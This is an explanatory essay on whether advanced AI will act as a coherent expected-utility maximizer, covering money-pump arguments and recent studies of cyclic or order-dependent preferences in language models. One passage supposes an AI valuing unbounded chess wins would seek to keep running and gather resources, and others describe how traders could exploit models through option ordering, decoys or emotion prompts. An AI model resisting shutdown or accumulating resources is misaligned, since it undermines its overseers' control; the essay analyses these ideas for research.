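Continuity has less support. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than accept any risk of C, however small, for a chance of A. Bales shows that such an agent would pay a penny to avoid any risk of C, even one in a billion. But paying the penny reduces the risk, so it isn't a sure loss. He thinks an advanced AI might well behave like this, for example if it gave infinite weight to preventing an infinite amount of suffering.

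### Would an AI avoid every possible loss?

Bales divides the case for expecting advanced AI to maximize expected utility into three claims, and rejects all of them:

- Exploitability: a money pump supports each of the four conditions.
- Avoidance: advanced AI won't be exploitable.
- Informativeness: knowing that an AI will act as if it maximized expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

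He rejects the first claim because continuity lacks a money pump. He doesn't rely on Thornley's objection, and even suspects, without arguing for it, that an exploitability argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour.

People who expect AI to avoid exploitation point out that developers will put great effort into making their systems competent. Bales agrees that this effort would reduce exploitability but doubts that it would eliminate it. Companies survive fierce competition even though their boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. This is weak evidence about AI, because a board makes few decisions and no one can offer it thousands of trades a day.

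His other reasons are stronger. A weakness does no harm if nobody exploits it, and to exploit this one a trader would need to know the AI's preferences and control the goods the AI cared about. Such a trader could often do better with lies, threats or superior information, which a consistent utility function does not protect against. Full protection would also require maximizing expected utility over a detailed description of the world, which takes more computation than any realistic system could perform. Developers could put the same effort into making the AI better at, say, finance.

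Bales therefore defends a weaker version of Avoidance, which says that attempts to make AI competent will push it closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations it often meets or where exploitation is a serious risk. An AI could fit this version and still have cyclic preferences among options that nobody ever offers it.

### Does any behaviour fit some utility function?

The claim about informativeness faces an objection that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised in 2018. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains it, whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks the agent's actual history of behaviour above every other.

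Bales applies this to an agent that appears to be the victim of a money pump. The agent has an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. We can say that it cares about when it has each fruit: it most wants a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. On this description, its preferences aren't cyclic, and it got everything it wanted for three cents.

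Katja Grace notes in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that if every possible sequence of behaviour is consistent with maximizing expected utility, then learning that an agent maximizes expected utility rules out no behaviour. So it doesn't tell us that the agent will pursue goals in any ordinary sense.

The coherence argument's conclusion is true of every AI, including one that goes round a cycle forever, if outcomes can include any detail of an agent's history. Limiting outcomes to things like fruit and money allows real predictions, but the argument then has to assume that the AI cares about nothing else, and Thornley's objection about completeness applies.

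Yudkowsky avoids the first problem by specifying what the people in his examples want. One of them, a hospital administrator called Robert, cares only about how many lives he saves. If Robert spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved more lives with the same money. We can criticize his choices because we know his goal. Shah has accepted that such arguments have content once we know which resources matter to a system, or how it would behave in situations it hasn't yet met. He objects to predicting what an AI will do solely from the fact that it is intelligent.

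Bales's remedy is to find out what kinds of utility function an advanced AI is likely to have, perhaps by studying how developers train current systems. He considers an AI that gains one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, at any place or time, with no cap on the total. This AI would have a reason to stay in operation and gather resources so that it could play more games. A chess program whose utility depended only on winning its current game would have much less reason to do either, although a single utility function describes it too.

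## Do language models have cyclic preferences, and can they be exploited?

Language models sometimes choose A over B, B over C and C over A. In tests published since 2025, this was rare when the options were very different or came with numbers to compare. Inconsistency was much more common when the options were moral wrongs or differed only slightly. Some of it depended on which option the researchers listed first, so it doesn't always reflect a settled preference. The models answered separate questions in these experiments, and no trader tried to take money from them by leading them round a cycle.

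### Unlike outcomes, gambles and portfolios

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. In each question, the model had to choose between two of these outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about pairs in both orders and combined the answers. They then estimated how likely a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes were to form a cycle. The probability fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest.

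Answering by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The largest models were therefore far more consistent than chance. But a trader needs only one cycle to exploit a model. There are about 20.7 million sets of three among 500 outcomes, so a 1% rate would make about 200,000 of them cyclic.

Song and colleagues gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models the kind of gambles that Tversky had used with students. They wrote the prizes and chances in six formats and collected 60,000 choices. As researchers do with people, they tested whether the majority choices fitted a single ranking and whether all the choices could have come from a mixture of rankings. Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity. Seven of these involved one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and none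 involved the base models, which Meta had not trained to hold conversations or follow instructions.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, again by answering with a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected return of 2% to 18% and a standard deviation, a measure of risk, of 10% to 55%. When a model chose A over B and B over C, they checked whether it also chose A over C. Random answers would pass half the time. Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every time, and seven other models passed at least 95% of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku passed only 85.7% of the time, so about one time in seven it chose C over A, completing a cycle.

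A simple formula fits most of these choices:

value = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures how much the model dislikes risk. For Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Buchanan and Foster estimated β at about 0.005. A portfolio with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20% is then worth 12 − 0.005 × (144 + 400) = 9.28, and one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% is worth 5 − 0.005 × (25 + 100) = 4.375. In the seven models whose internal scores the researchers could read, the formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one portfolio to another. If a model values each portfolio by such a formula, regardless of the alternative, its preferences can't be cyclic.

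### Outcomes that differ slightly

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements describing outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, ranging in small steps from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A model then chose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. If the model prefers better versions to worse ones, it should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when each is paired with the same statement.

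Preferences can form a cycle when the newer version wins less often against a rival than the older version did. For example, a model may prefer version 5 to version 4, usually choose version 4 over the rival, and usually choose the rival over version 5.

With 100 ladders and 30 rivals, each model produced 3,000 runs of seven win rates. The win rate never fell in 10.1% to 80.1% of runs, depending on the model. Yet when asked to compare two versions from the same ladder directly, the models chose the better one 91% to 99% of the time. They could tell which version was better but didn't reliably apply that judgement when comparing each version with a rival.

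Larger models were not always more consistent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 54.1%, and Meta's much older Llama 3.1 8B 60.0%. These scores are compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, because three outcomes picked at random from 500 usually differ a lot, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together. The size of the gaps also affected the choices of Tversky's students.

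The ladder test is strict. A drop from ten wins to nine counts as a fall, and if each of the six steps had an independent 5% chance of a fall, only 74% of runs would pass. The lowest score came from a base version of GLM-4.5, which the researchers scored from its word probabilities, where even a tiny drop would show. On average across the models, a curve that moved in only one direction accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates, so most of the falls were probably small.

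The test is too lenient in another respect. A run also passes if the win rate never changes, so a model that always chose the rival would score 100%. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, also wrote the ladders, which may have helped it.

### The order of the options

A model that always chooses the first option listed can appear to have cyclic preferences. Offered A or B, then B or C, then C or A, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If researchers reverse the order of the options in each question, the cycle reverses too. If they combine the two sets of answers, the model chooses each option half the time and seems to have no preferences.

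Such a model would pass most of these tests. It would satisfy both of Song and colleagues' conditions, because 50-50 choices fit a ranking in which all options tie. It would also score 100% on the ladders, with every version winning ten times out of 20, but the direct comparisons between versions would expose it.

Some real models come close to this when the options are equally good. Buchanan and Foster offered each model two identical portfolios, labelled A and B. GPT-4o chose one letter over the other more than 99% of the time on average, and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B split its choices most evenly, at about 58% to 42%.

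Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias does no economic harm when the portfolios are identical. But order could also decide a choice between two options that are nearly equal in value. The paper's transitivity scores don't measure how often that happens, because they are calculated after averaging the two orders. A trader could always list first the option he wanted the model to take, so a model that looks transitive in these tests might still pay for a cycle of trades.

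A useless third option can have a similar effect. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the other two. This changed every model's odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. The average score corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 15 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. A trader could use such decoys to sway a close choice.

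### What averaging hides

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which produced 12 sets of answers per model. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model to avoid the randomness of sampling.

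Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking, meaning that the model gave the worse-ranked wrong at least a 50% probability in every pair. Coin tosses would have fitted a single ranking in only about one set in 400. But most of these rankings were weak. Only eight sets had a probability of at least 90% on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets could have come from a mixture of rankings.

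Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, the Grok model went from treating physical harm as the worst wrong to treating it as the second least bad. Reordering the options gives a model no good reason to rank the principles differently, whereas a change in severity might, since the wrongs themselves are then different.

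When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the answers looked much more orderly. Four of the five models now fitted a single ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, like most of the people who had taken a similar test. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the 12 sets behind it. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

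| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 30% | A cycle |
| Reversed order | 70% | 20% | 90% | Ranking A, C, B |
| Average | 80% | 55% | 60% | Ranking A, B, C |

The average may fairly summarize the model's tendency, but anyone who uses or trades with the model gets its answer to one version of the question.

The headline figures from these studies are also hard to compare, because each test counts failures in its own way:

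| What the model compares | What counts as a failure | Failures if answers were random | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes picked at random | A cycle | 25% | Below 1% in the largest models |
| Three portfolios | A third answer that contradicts a chain | 50% | 0% to 14% |
| Seven moral wrongs | Any cycle among the seven | More than 99% | 40% |
| Seven versions of an outcome against one rival | Any fall in the win rate | More than 99% | 20% to 90% |

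A set of seven wrongs contains 35 groups of three, and one cycle is enough to make the whole set fail. The 24 failed sets could therefore contain as few as 24 cycles among their 840 groups, or about 3%. The true number is probably higher, since the averaged answers of one model, Llama 4, contained 11 cycles.

The studies also differ in how much evidence they require. Song and colleagues counted a failure only when the data clearly favoured intransitive choice, while Wasson and colleagues counted any violation, however slight. A model that was almost indifferent between three options could therefore pass Song's test and fail Wasson's.

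### Reasoning before the answer

Most of these results come from models that had to answer at once, with a single letter or number. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning, meaning that the model could first write out its thoughts. The table gives the share of runs in which the win rate never fell:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
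| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Five of the six models improved, and the least consistent one gained the most. Some of the gain may come from win rates that stopped changing. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning reduced the share of runs with a statistically clear trend, for example from 86.1% to 76.8% in Nano. An unchanging win rate is reasonable if the rival is better than all seven versions, but it is weaker evidence of consistent values than one that rises with each improvement.

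*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested models on the four conditions for maximizing expected utility: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models could answer "Indifferent", and they failed completeness if their choice changed with the order of the options. One test of transitivity compared telling a lie that saves a life, letting someone die by staying silent, and telling a truth that leads to a death. Models that reasoned before answering met the conditions more often. However, the questions about continuity and independence told the model to maximize its money, so good scores there may only show that the model could calculate average winnings.

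That ability helps explain why reasoning makes choices more consistent. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average winnings exceeded the sure payment. Calculating average winnings, like using the portfolio formula, gives each option a fixed value, which rules out a cycle.

No such calculation exists for many moral and political choices. In Ajayi and colleagues' tests, the average score on ladders about personal freedom was 38% for models without reasoning and 39% for models with it. On ladders about life and species, the scores were 68% and 89%. These categories had three and four ladders, so the comparison is only suggestive. Ajayi and colleagues think models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from.

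### Must a next-word predictor choose in a circle?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models are bound to have cyclic preferences because of how they work, and that making them larger won't help. The argument has four steps:

1. A language model gives each possible next word a probability. It answers with the likeliest word, or picks one at random according to the probabilities.
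2. In an ideally rational model, the probabilities for related questions fit together. For choices between options, this means that they all come from one set of probabilities over possible rankings.
3. A model that has learned to predict varied text will spread its probability over several rankings.
4. For some options, the likeliest answers will then form a cycle.

In Goldstein's example, the model considers four rankings of A, B and C:

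| Ranking | Probability | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | 20% | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | 20% | Yes | No | Yes |
| C, B, A | 20% | No | No | Yes |
| Total for "yes" | | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A model that always gives the most likely answer will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This cycle arises as it does in majority voting, with possible rankings in place of voters. If the model instead picks each answer at random according to the probabilities, its three answers will form a cycle in one direction or the other 28% of the time.

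Goldstein uses the same idea to construct a set of losing bets. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model considers three views of their chances:

| Probability of the view | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

When asked for each probability separately, the model gives the most likely answer, which is 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". It gives 30% for "A or B" because two of the three views agree on that figure. If each bet pays $100, the model would spend $70 on separate bets on A and B and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. Whatever happens, it receives as much in payouts as it owes, so it loses $40. A person who averaged the three views would answer 21%, 25% and 46%, and the first two correctly add up to the third.

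These examples show that a next-word predictor can make cyclic choices, but not that it must. Suppose a model assigns 30% probability to the ranking A > B > C, 20% each to A > C > B and B > A > C, and 10% to each of the other three. It then prefers A to B with 60% probability, B to C with 60%, and A to C with 70%, so its most likely answers follow the ranking A > B > C. This model has no cycle even though it spreads its probability over all six rankings, contrary to Goldstein's claim that a cycle will appear once a model spreads its probability over enough rankings.

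A longer list of options doesn't make a cycle inevitable. In the Bradley-Terry formula, each option has a score, and the option with the higher score is more likely to be chosen. A model whose choices followed this formula could be uncertain about every pair, yet its most likely choices would never form a cycle.

The second and third steps are also doubtful as descriptions of real models. Only 13 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets could have come from a mixture of rankings, so the probabilities in the other 47 did not fit together as the second step requires. Goldstein could reply that the second step is a standard for ideal rationality, so models that fail it are irrational in a different way.

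Goldstein defends the third step by arguing that training penalizes extreme predictions. But in half of its sets, GPT-5.2 gave one answer at least 90% probability for every pair, and Ajayi and colleagues found that most win rates were close to 0% or 100%.

Goldstein is more convincing about models that pick their answers at random. Even if such a model followed a ranking with 99% probability on each pair, about 1% of its sets of three answers would form a cycle. This error rate is low and falls further as the model becomes more certain.

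### Memory, reasoning and stored rankings

Goldstein makes an exception for choices within one conversation. A model that can see that it has already chosen A over B and B over C can choose A over C to stay consistent. Its answers to the first few questions then determine its ranking, which might differ in another conversation. The model resembles a resolute agent, except that its plan lasts only until the conversation ends.

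Reasoning before answering gives a similar benefit on a smaller scale. Once the model has written that A is worth seven and B five, it will almost certainly choose A, but in a new conversation it might write different numbers. Goldstein's argument therefore still has some force when the reasoning could reasonably go either way, as with a moral dilemma, but little when the model reaches the same numbers in every conversation, as with average winnings.

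For a fixed list of options, a program around the model can make the whole system's choices transitive, even if the model's own choices form cycles. Before trading begins, the program asks the model to compare every pair in both orders, ranks the options by number of wins, breaks ties by a fixed rule, and saves the ranking. When someone offers B for A, the program consults the saved ranking instead of asking the model again.

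Goldstein considers a similar repair inside the model. The model would treat its answers about A and B and about B and C as basic, and derive its answer about A and C from them. The objection is that this would make the model worse at predicting text. An outside program avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model's predictions. Its weakness is that the saved ranking gives no protection if a trader describes A in new words and the program treats it as a new option.

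Goldstein also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a hostile AI, and that keeping conversations short might preserve this weakness. The plan would fail against any AI that kept a record of its choices or used a program like the one above.

### Could a trader take a model's money?

The most direct sign that a trader could profit comes from Tak and colleagues, who asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell an everyday item, such as a mug or an umbrella, and the highest price they would pay for it. People usually want more for something they own than they would pay for it. All the models did the opposite. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B would sell for $5.17 on average but would pay $7.89.

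If a model acted on those prices, a trader could sell it a mug for $7.80, buy the mug back for $5.20, and keep $2.60. The model's preferences would form a cycle, because it would prefer the mug to $7.80, $7.80 to $5.20, and $5.20 to the mug.

Tak and colleagues tested whether the model had set a low selling price because the question suggested that the owner wanted to get rid of the item. In a new prompt, they described the item as an unexpected gift that someone had asked to buy. The average selling price was then $4.13, still well below the buying price. But they asked about buying and selling separately and carried out no trades. A model with a record of having just paid $7.80 might refuse to sell for $5.20.

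Tak and colleagues also found that telling a model to act out an emotion could change its choices. When Qwen3-4B acted afraid, it refused nearly every gamble. When it acted angry, it gambled more often, even when the average winnings were smaller than the sure payment. A trader who controlled the prompt might sell the model a gamble while it acted angry and buy the gamble back for less while it acted afraid. The model would lose money because its preferences had changed, not because they were cyclic.

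Random answers can cost a model money too. If a model refuses a bad trade 70% of the time and a trader offers it in ten separate conversations, the model has about a 97% chance of accepting at least once. A person would remember having refused and might become suspicious. It therefore matters less to a trader who can keep starting again whether the model's inconsistency is noise or a stable cycle.

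Losses across separate conversations may not count as exploitation in the strict sense, because the trader remembers earlier offers that the model can't see. The model's owner would still lose the money. To find out whether a model's preferences were at fault, researchers would have to give it a budget, describe all the offers at the start, keep the trades in one conversation, and vary the order of the options. They would then count how often the model ended up with less than it could have kept for free.

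None of these studies did this, so their scores can't show how much a trader could take, or whether a model would keep losing after the first round. The newest models in their consistency tests were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and later models may behave differently.

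## Would an advanced agent keep its cycles?

An advanced agent would probably lose the cyclic preferences that leave it worse off, but it might keep the rest. Training discourages a cycle only when acting on it lowers the agent's score. An agent that can revise its own values may also have good reason to break a cycle, but its preferences don't determine which of them it should give up.

### Penalizing inconsistency directly

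Developers could deliberately train against cycles. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a penalty that developers can calculate from a model's choices, without anyone judging which choices are right. The developer gives the model a role, such as grocery shopper, and a budget to divide among goods at stated prices, then repeats the exercise at other prices. If the model buys one basket when it could have afforded another, we can infer that it likes the first at least as much. If the rejected basket was cheaper, we can infer a strict preference, because the model could have bought it and had money left for more.

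The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out any cycle of revealed preferences that includes a strict one. It is Suzumura consistency applied to purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains all of them.

To turn this pass-or-fail test into a penalty, Andrews uses an efficiency index, also from Afriat. We count a basket as affordable only if it costs no more than a certain fraction of what the model spent, and we look for the largest fraction at which no forbidden circle remains. The penalty is one minus that fraction. The money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum applied to American households, is an alternative. Their index and the penalty agree on the household that paid $10 for each of two baskets when it could have had the other for $8, but small changes to the example separate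 them:

| | Week 1: spent, and cost of other basket | Week 2: spent, and cost of other basket | Efficiency penalty | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | $10, $8 | $10, $8 | 20% | 20% |
| Bread and cheese both cost $1 in week 2 | $10, $8 | $6, $6 | 0% | 12.5% |
| The same, but the household buys a cent less cheese in week 2 | $10, $7.99 | $5.99, $6 | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, the household violates GARP, but the efficiency penalty doesn't detect it, because shrinking the week 2 budget by any amount makes the other basket unaffordable and removes the cycle. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random solves this problem, because exact ties then have zero probability. The money pump index does detect the violation, but it drops from 12.5% to zero with a change of one cent's worth of cheese, and such sudden jumps make it a poor guide for gradual training.

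Andrews proposes the penalty but does not train a model with it. The penalty would often be small on existing tests of this kind. In a 2023 experiment that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5's average efficiency index was above 0.997 for choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others. But those tests involved only two goods at a time, and a 2025 study found that giving models specialized roles, such as "biotechnology expert", made them much less consistent. Andrews would test consistency within each role, so a model could pass both as a shopper and as an investor and still lose money to a trader who could switch its role.

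A model can also pass every test and still have bad goals. A shopping assistant that spent its user's whole budget on cheese, whatever the prices, would satisfy GARP, since it would act as if it maximized the amount of cheese. Andrews therefore treats the penalty as an addition to other training signals, which have to determine the model's goals.

### Does ordinary training penalize cycles?

A model can lose by choosing in a circle even if nobody exploits it. Suppose its training gives three points for cup A, two for B and one for C. A model that picks C over A gives up two points whenever that pair comes up, so training pushes it to switch. Whether this happens depends on how the developers score its choices:

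| Training | Effect on the cycle |
|---|---|
| Each cup earns a different fixed score | Some choice in the cycle earns less than its alternative, so training works against it |
| All three cups earn the same score | None |
| The model never has to choose between A and C | No direct effect on that choice |
| Judges reward whichever cup a majority prefers, and the majorities form a cycle | Training rewards the cycle |

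Scoring outcomes doesn't always favour agents that rank the options on offer, either. Natural selection can favour choices that look circular, as in the model where one food gave animals a clue about what they would find next.

The best evidence that ordinary training improves consistency comes from forecasting. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and others, who rewarded a model for predicting events correctly. The model's forecasts became harder to exploit with combinations of bets, although the researchers had not trained it for that. This makes sense for probabilities because, if a model's forecasts contradict one another, some consistent set of forecasts would be more accurate whatever happened. Rewarding accuracy therefore indirectly rewards consistency.

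Unlike a forecast, a preference for C over A can't be proved wrong by any event, so the forecasting result gives little reason to expect training to remove cycles among options that earn equal scores. Larger models and models that reason before choosing are often more consistent, but the experiments on their choices didn't test whether ordinary training was the cause.

### A force towards coherence

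Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, argues that inconsistent preferences create an incentive to get rid of them. The agent may want to stop wasting resources, its makers may want a less wasteful product, and consistent competitors may outdo it. In one example, an assistant makes three decisions for its user:

| Decision | Weekly cost | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a gym membership | $5 | Ordinary access |
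| Upgrade | $7 | Ordinary access and morning classes |
| Take a discount for using the gym only in the evening | $6 | Evening access |

The user now pays a dollar more than at the start and can use the gym less. As Shah pointed out, some utility function ranks this exact sequence of decisions above every other. Grace replies that the assistant's real goals are what matter. If it wants its user to have money and a good membership but weighs them differently in each comparison, those goals give it a reason to change.

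Grace also expects such an agent to end up with values close to those it started with. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start valuing something unrelated. It would also pursue its goals more effectively after settling, because it would waste less.

In the discussion of the AI Impacts essay, Shah agreed that an agent that already cares about something has a reason to pursue it more consistently, but said he didn't know how strong this effect was. Grace thought the effect was probably absent in a system with no goals. In other systems, it might matter as soon as they have any goals, or stay weak until they pursue them almost perfectly.

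The researcher Richard Ngo had a more basic objection, that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent, as opposed to a mathematical one, to maximize expected utility. He compares utility to the health points of characters in computer games. A doctor might find such a number useful for deciding whom to treat first, but would be foolish to design an artificial liver to maximize it. This objection is weaker against the case against cycles than against expected utility in general, because we don't need a full theory of an agent's goals to observe it paying for three swaps and ending up where it started.

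Human behavior suggests that the pressure toward coherent preferences can act slowly. Grace notes that after hundreds of thousands of years, people still choose inconsistently in Allais's puzzle about certain and uncertain millions. An AI that could edit itself might change much faster, because the strength of the incentive to fix an inconsistency depends partly on how hard it is to fix.

The pressure to remove a cycle may also end before the cycle is gone. Removing it helps the agent by preventing losses, but a plan or a memory of past refusals can prevent the same losses. The coffee drinker prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Once she has planned to refuse every offer, changing her preferences saves her nothing more, although she might still change them to avoid the effort of following plans. An agent also has little reason to look for cycles among options it will never meet.

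### Replacing several values with a simpler one

An agent's values could become more consistent even if inconsistency did it no harm. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarians, for example, start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. In Ngo's account, the agent balances simplicity against conservatism (preserving the values and goals it already has).

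Training could do this to an AI, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. An AI might also work out for itself which new value best summarizes its old ones, and training might then make the change permanent.

The coffee drinker cares about taste and cutting down on sugar. If she came to see both as parts of a long and pleasant life, and scored each cup by how much it contributed to that life, her cycle would disappear. But a simple rule can also produce a cycle, as it did when the tenant chose whichever flat won on two of three criteria. Simplifying an agent's values removes its cycles only if the new rule scores each option independently of what it is compared with.

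It is also hard to predict which broader value would replace the old ones. Ngo suggests that an AI that valued obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions, while one that valued obedience and appearing trustworthy might come to value high reward.

Ngo expects that AIs may simplify their values less than people do. Brains have less capacity and less data than artificial networks, so people need simple rules more, and even people rarely try to systematize their taste in food. Values can also narrow. An AI that learned to acquire resources, and was then trained only in settings where money was the sole resource, might end up caring just about money. Simplifying or narrowing an agent's values could break a preference cycle by accident, but wouldn't necessarily do so.

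### Which preference should the agent give up?

Suppose the coffee drinker decides to replace her cycle with an ordinary ranking. The smallest change is to reverse one of her three preferences:

| Preference she reverses | New ranking | Her choice from all three cups |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | A |
| A over B | B, C, A | B |
| B over C | C, A, B | C |

If she judges each repair by the cup it would lead her to choose, her preferences over the repairs form the same cycle as her preferences over the cups. She prefers the repair that gives her A to the one that gives her B, the B repair to the C repair, and the C repair to the A repair.

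She still has a reason to make some repair. In the upfront pump, she pays ten cents to keep A. If she had stopped preferring C to A beforehand, she would have kept A for free, so doing nothing leaves her with a dominated outcome. But she would rather have made the repair that gives her C, and for every repair there is another whose outcome she prefers. Grace acknowledges in a footnote that there may be no right way for an agent to correct incoherent preferences.

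*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, represents each preference as an arrow in a diagram. The best repair is the complete ranking that requires adding and removing the fewest arrows. For the three cups, each of the three rankings in the table takes two changes, removing an arrow and adding its reverse, so they tie. Ties become more common as the number of options grows. About 28% of all possible diagrams with three options have a single smallest repair, compared with about 10% of those with five. These figures include diagrams with missing preferences, which also create ties.

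When several repairs tie, niplav suggests treating each resulting ranking as a voter. This doesn't help with a cycle of three. Majority voting reproduces the original cycle, as in McCulloch's election, and the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, produces a tie.

If the drinker is willing to have preferential gaps, she can remove one arrow without replacing it. She would then be safe from exploitation under Petersen's results, but she would still have to decide which preference to drop. Becoming indifferent between all the cups would also stop the pump, but she would lose all her preferences about coffee. niplav writes in an earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, that replacing an agent's preferences with total indifference would make little sense.

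The strengths of her preferences might break the tie. Suppose she would pay up to six cents to have A instead of B, five to have B instead of C, and one to have C instead of A. A method called HodgeRank, which niplav also discusses, finds the scores whose differences come closest to these amounts. Here it gives A three points, B one and C none, which in effect drops her weakest preference, C over A. But the maximal lottery for the same preferences chooses C half the time, A five times in twelve and B one time in twelve. HodgeRank puts C last and the maximal lottery chooses it most often, though both use the same information, and nothing in her preferences determines which method she should use.

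Someone else could decide how to revise an agent's cyclic preferences. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner study how to revise preferences when an authoritative source supplies new information, without giving up more of the old ones than necessary. A developer could be that source for an AI, but an agent repairing itself has none.

She could also choose a repair by rolling a die. This is more stable than choosing a cup by die, because the repair changes the preferences that would have made her regret the choice. If the die selects the ranking A, B, C and she adopts it at once, she no longer prefers C to A. But if she has time to reconsider before the change takes effect, she will prefer another repair and may never settle on one. Similarly, the three active units in McCulloch's net keep replacing one another.

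### The agent as a committee

We can also think about revision by treating the agent as a group of subagents, each with its own consistent goals. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, another wants mushrooms, and any change needs everyone's consent, so the committee keeps whichever of the two pizzas it already has. It has no fixed ranking of the two, but nobody can money-pump it.

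Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. Financial markets behave similarly, because what a market will accept depends on how wealth is divided among the traders. Competition usually penalizes waste, but not dependence on history in itself. Such systems could therefore survive without becoming utility maximizers.

A committee that must decide unanimously can have preferential gaps but not cycles, just like the pair of utility functions that represented the hotel assistant. A committee's choices can form a cycle only if some members can overrule others.

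Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, later argued that even the unanimous committee would not last, because its members could gain by making a contract. In their example, two friends called John and David value pizzas differently:

| Swap | Value to John | Value to David | Who would veto it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom for anchovy | 2 to 1 | 1 to 3 | John |
| Anchovy for pepperoni | 1 to 3 | 3 to 2 | David |
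| Both swaps | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | Neither |

If each gives up his veto, they can both gain by going from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni. But if the chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni came up three times as often as the chance to swap mushroom for anchovy, David would lose more than he gained. They can avoid this by drawing lots beforehand to decide who gives up his veto, with the odds set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Then the only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom.

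Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is possible whenever a group prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. If no such trio exists, a utility function already fits the group's choices. The members should therefore keep making contracts until the group acts as a single utility maximizer, under certain conditions:

| Condition | What happens if it fails |
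|---|---|
| The group starts without cycles | The argument doesn't apply |
| Members agree on how likely each offer is | There may be no odds that all of them accept |
| Contracts are binding | A member who loses the draw can use the veto again |
| Bargaining succeeds | The group may keep an arrangement that is worse for everyone |
| Whoever writes the contract looks ahead | Nobody has a reason to accept a worse pizza now for a better one later |

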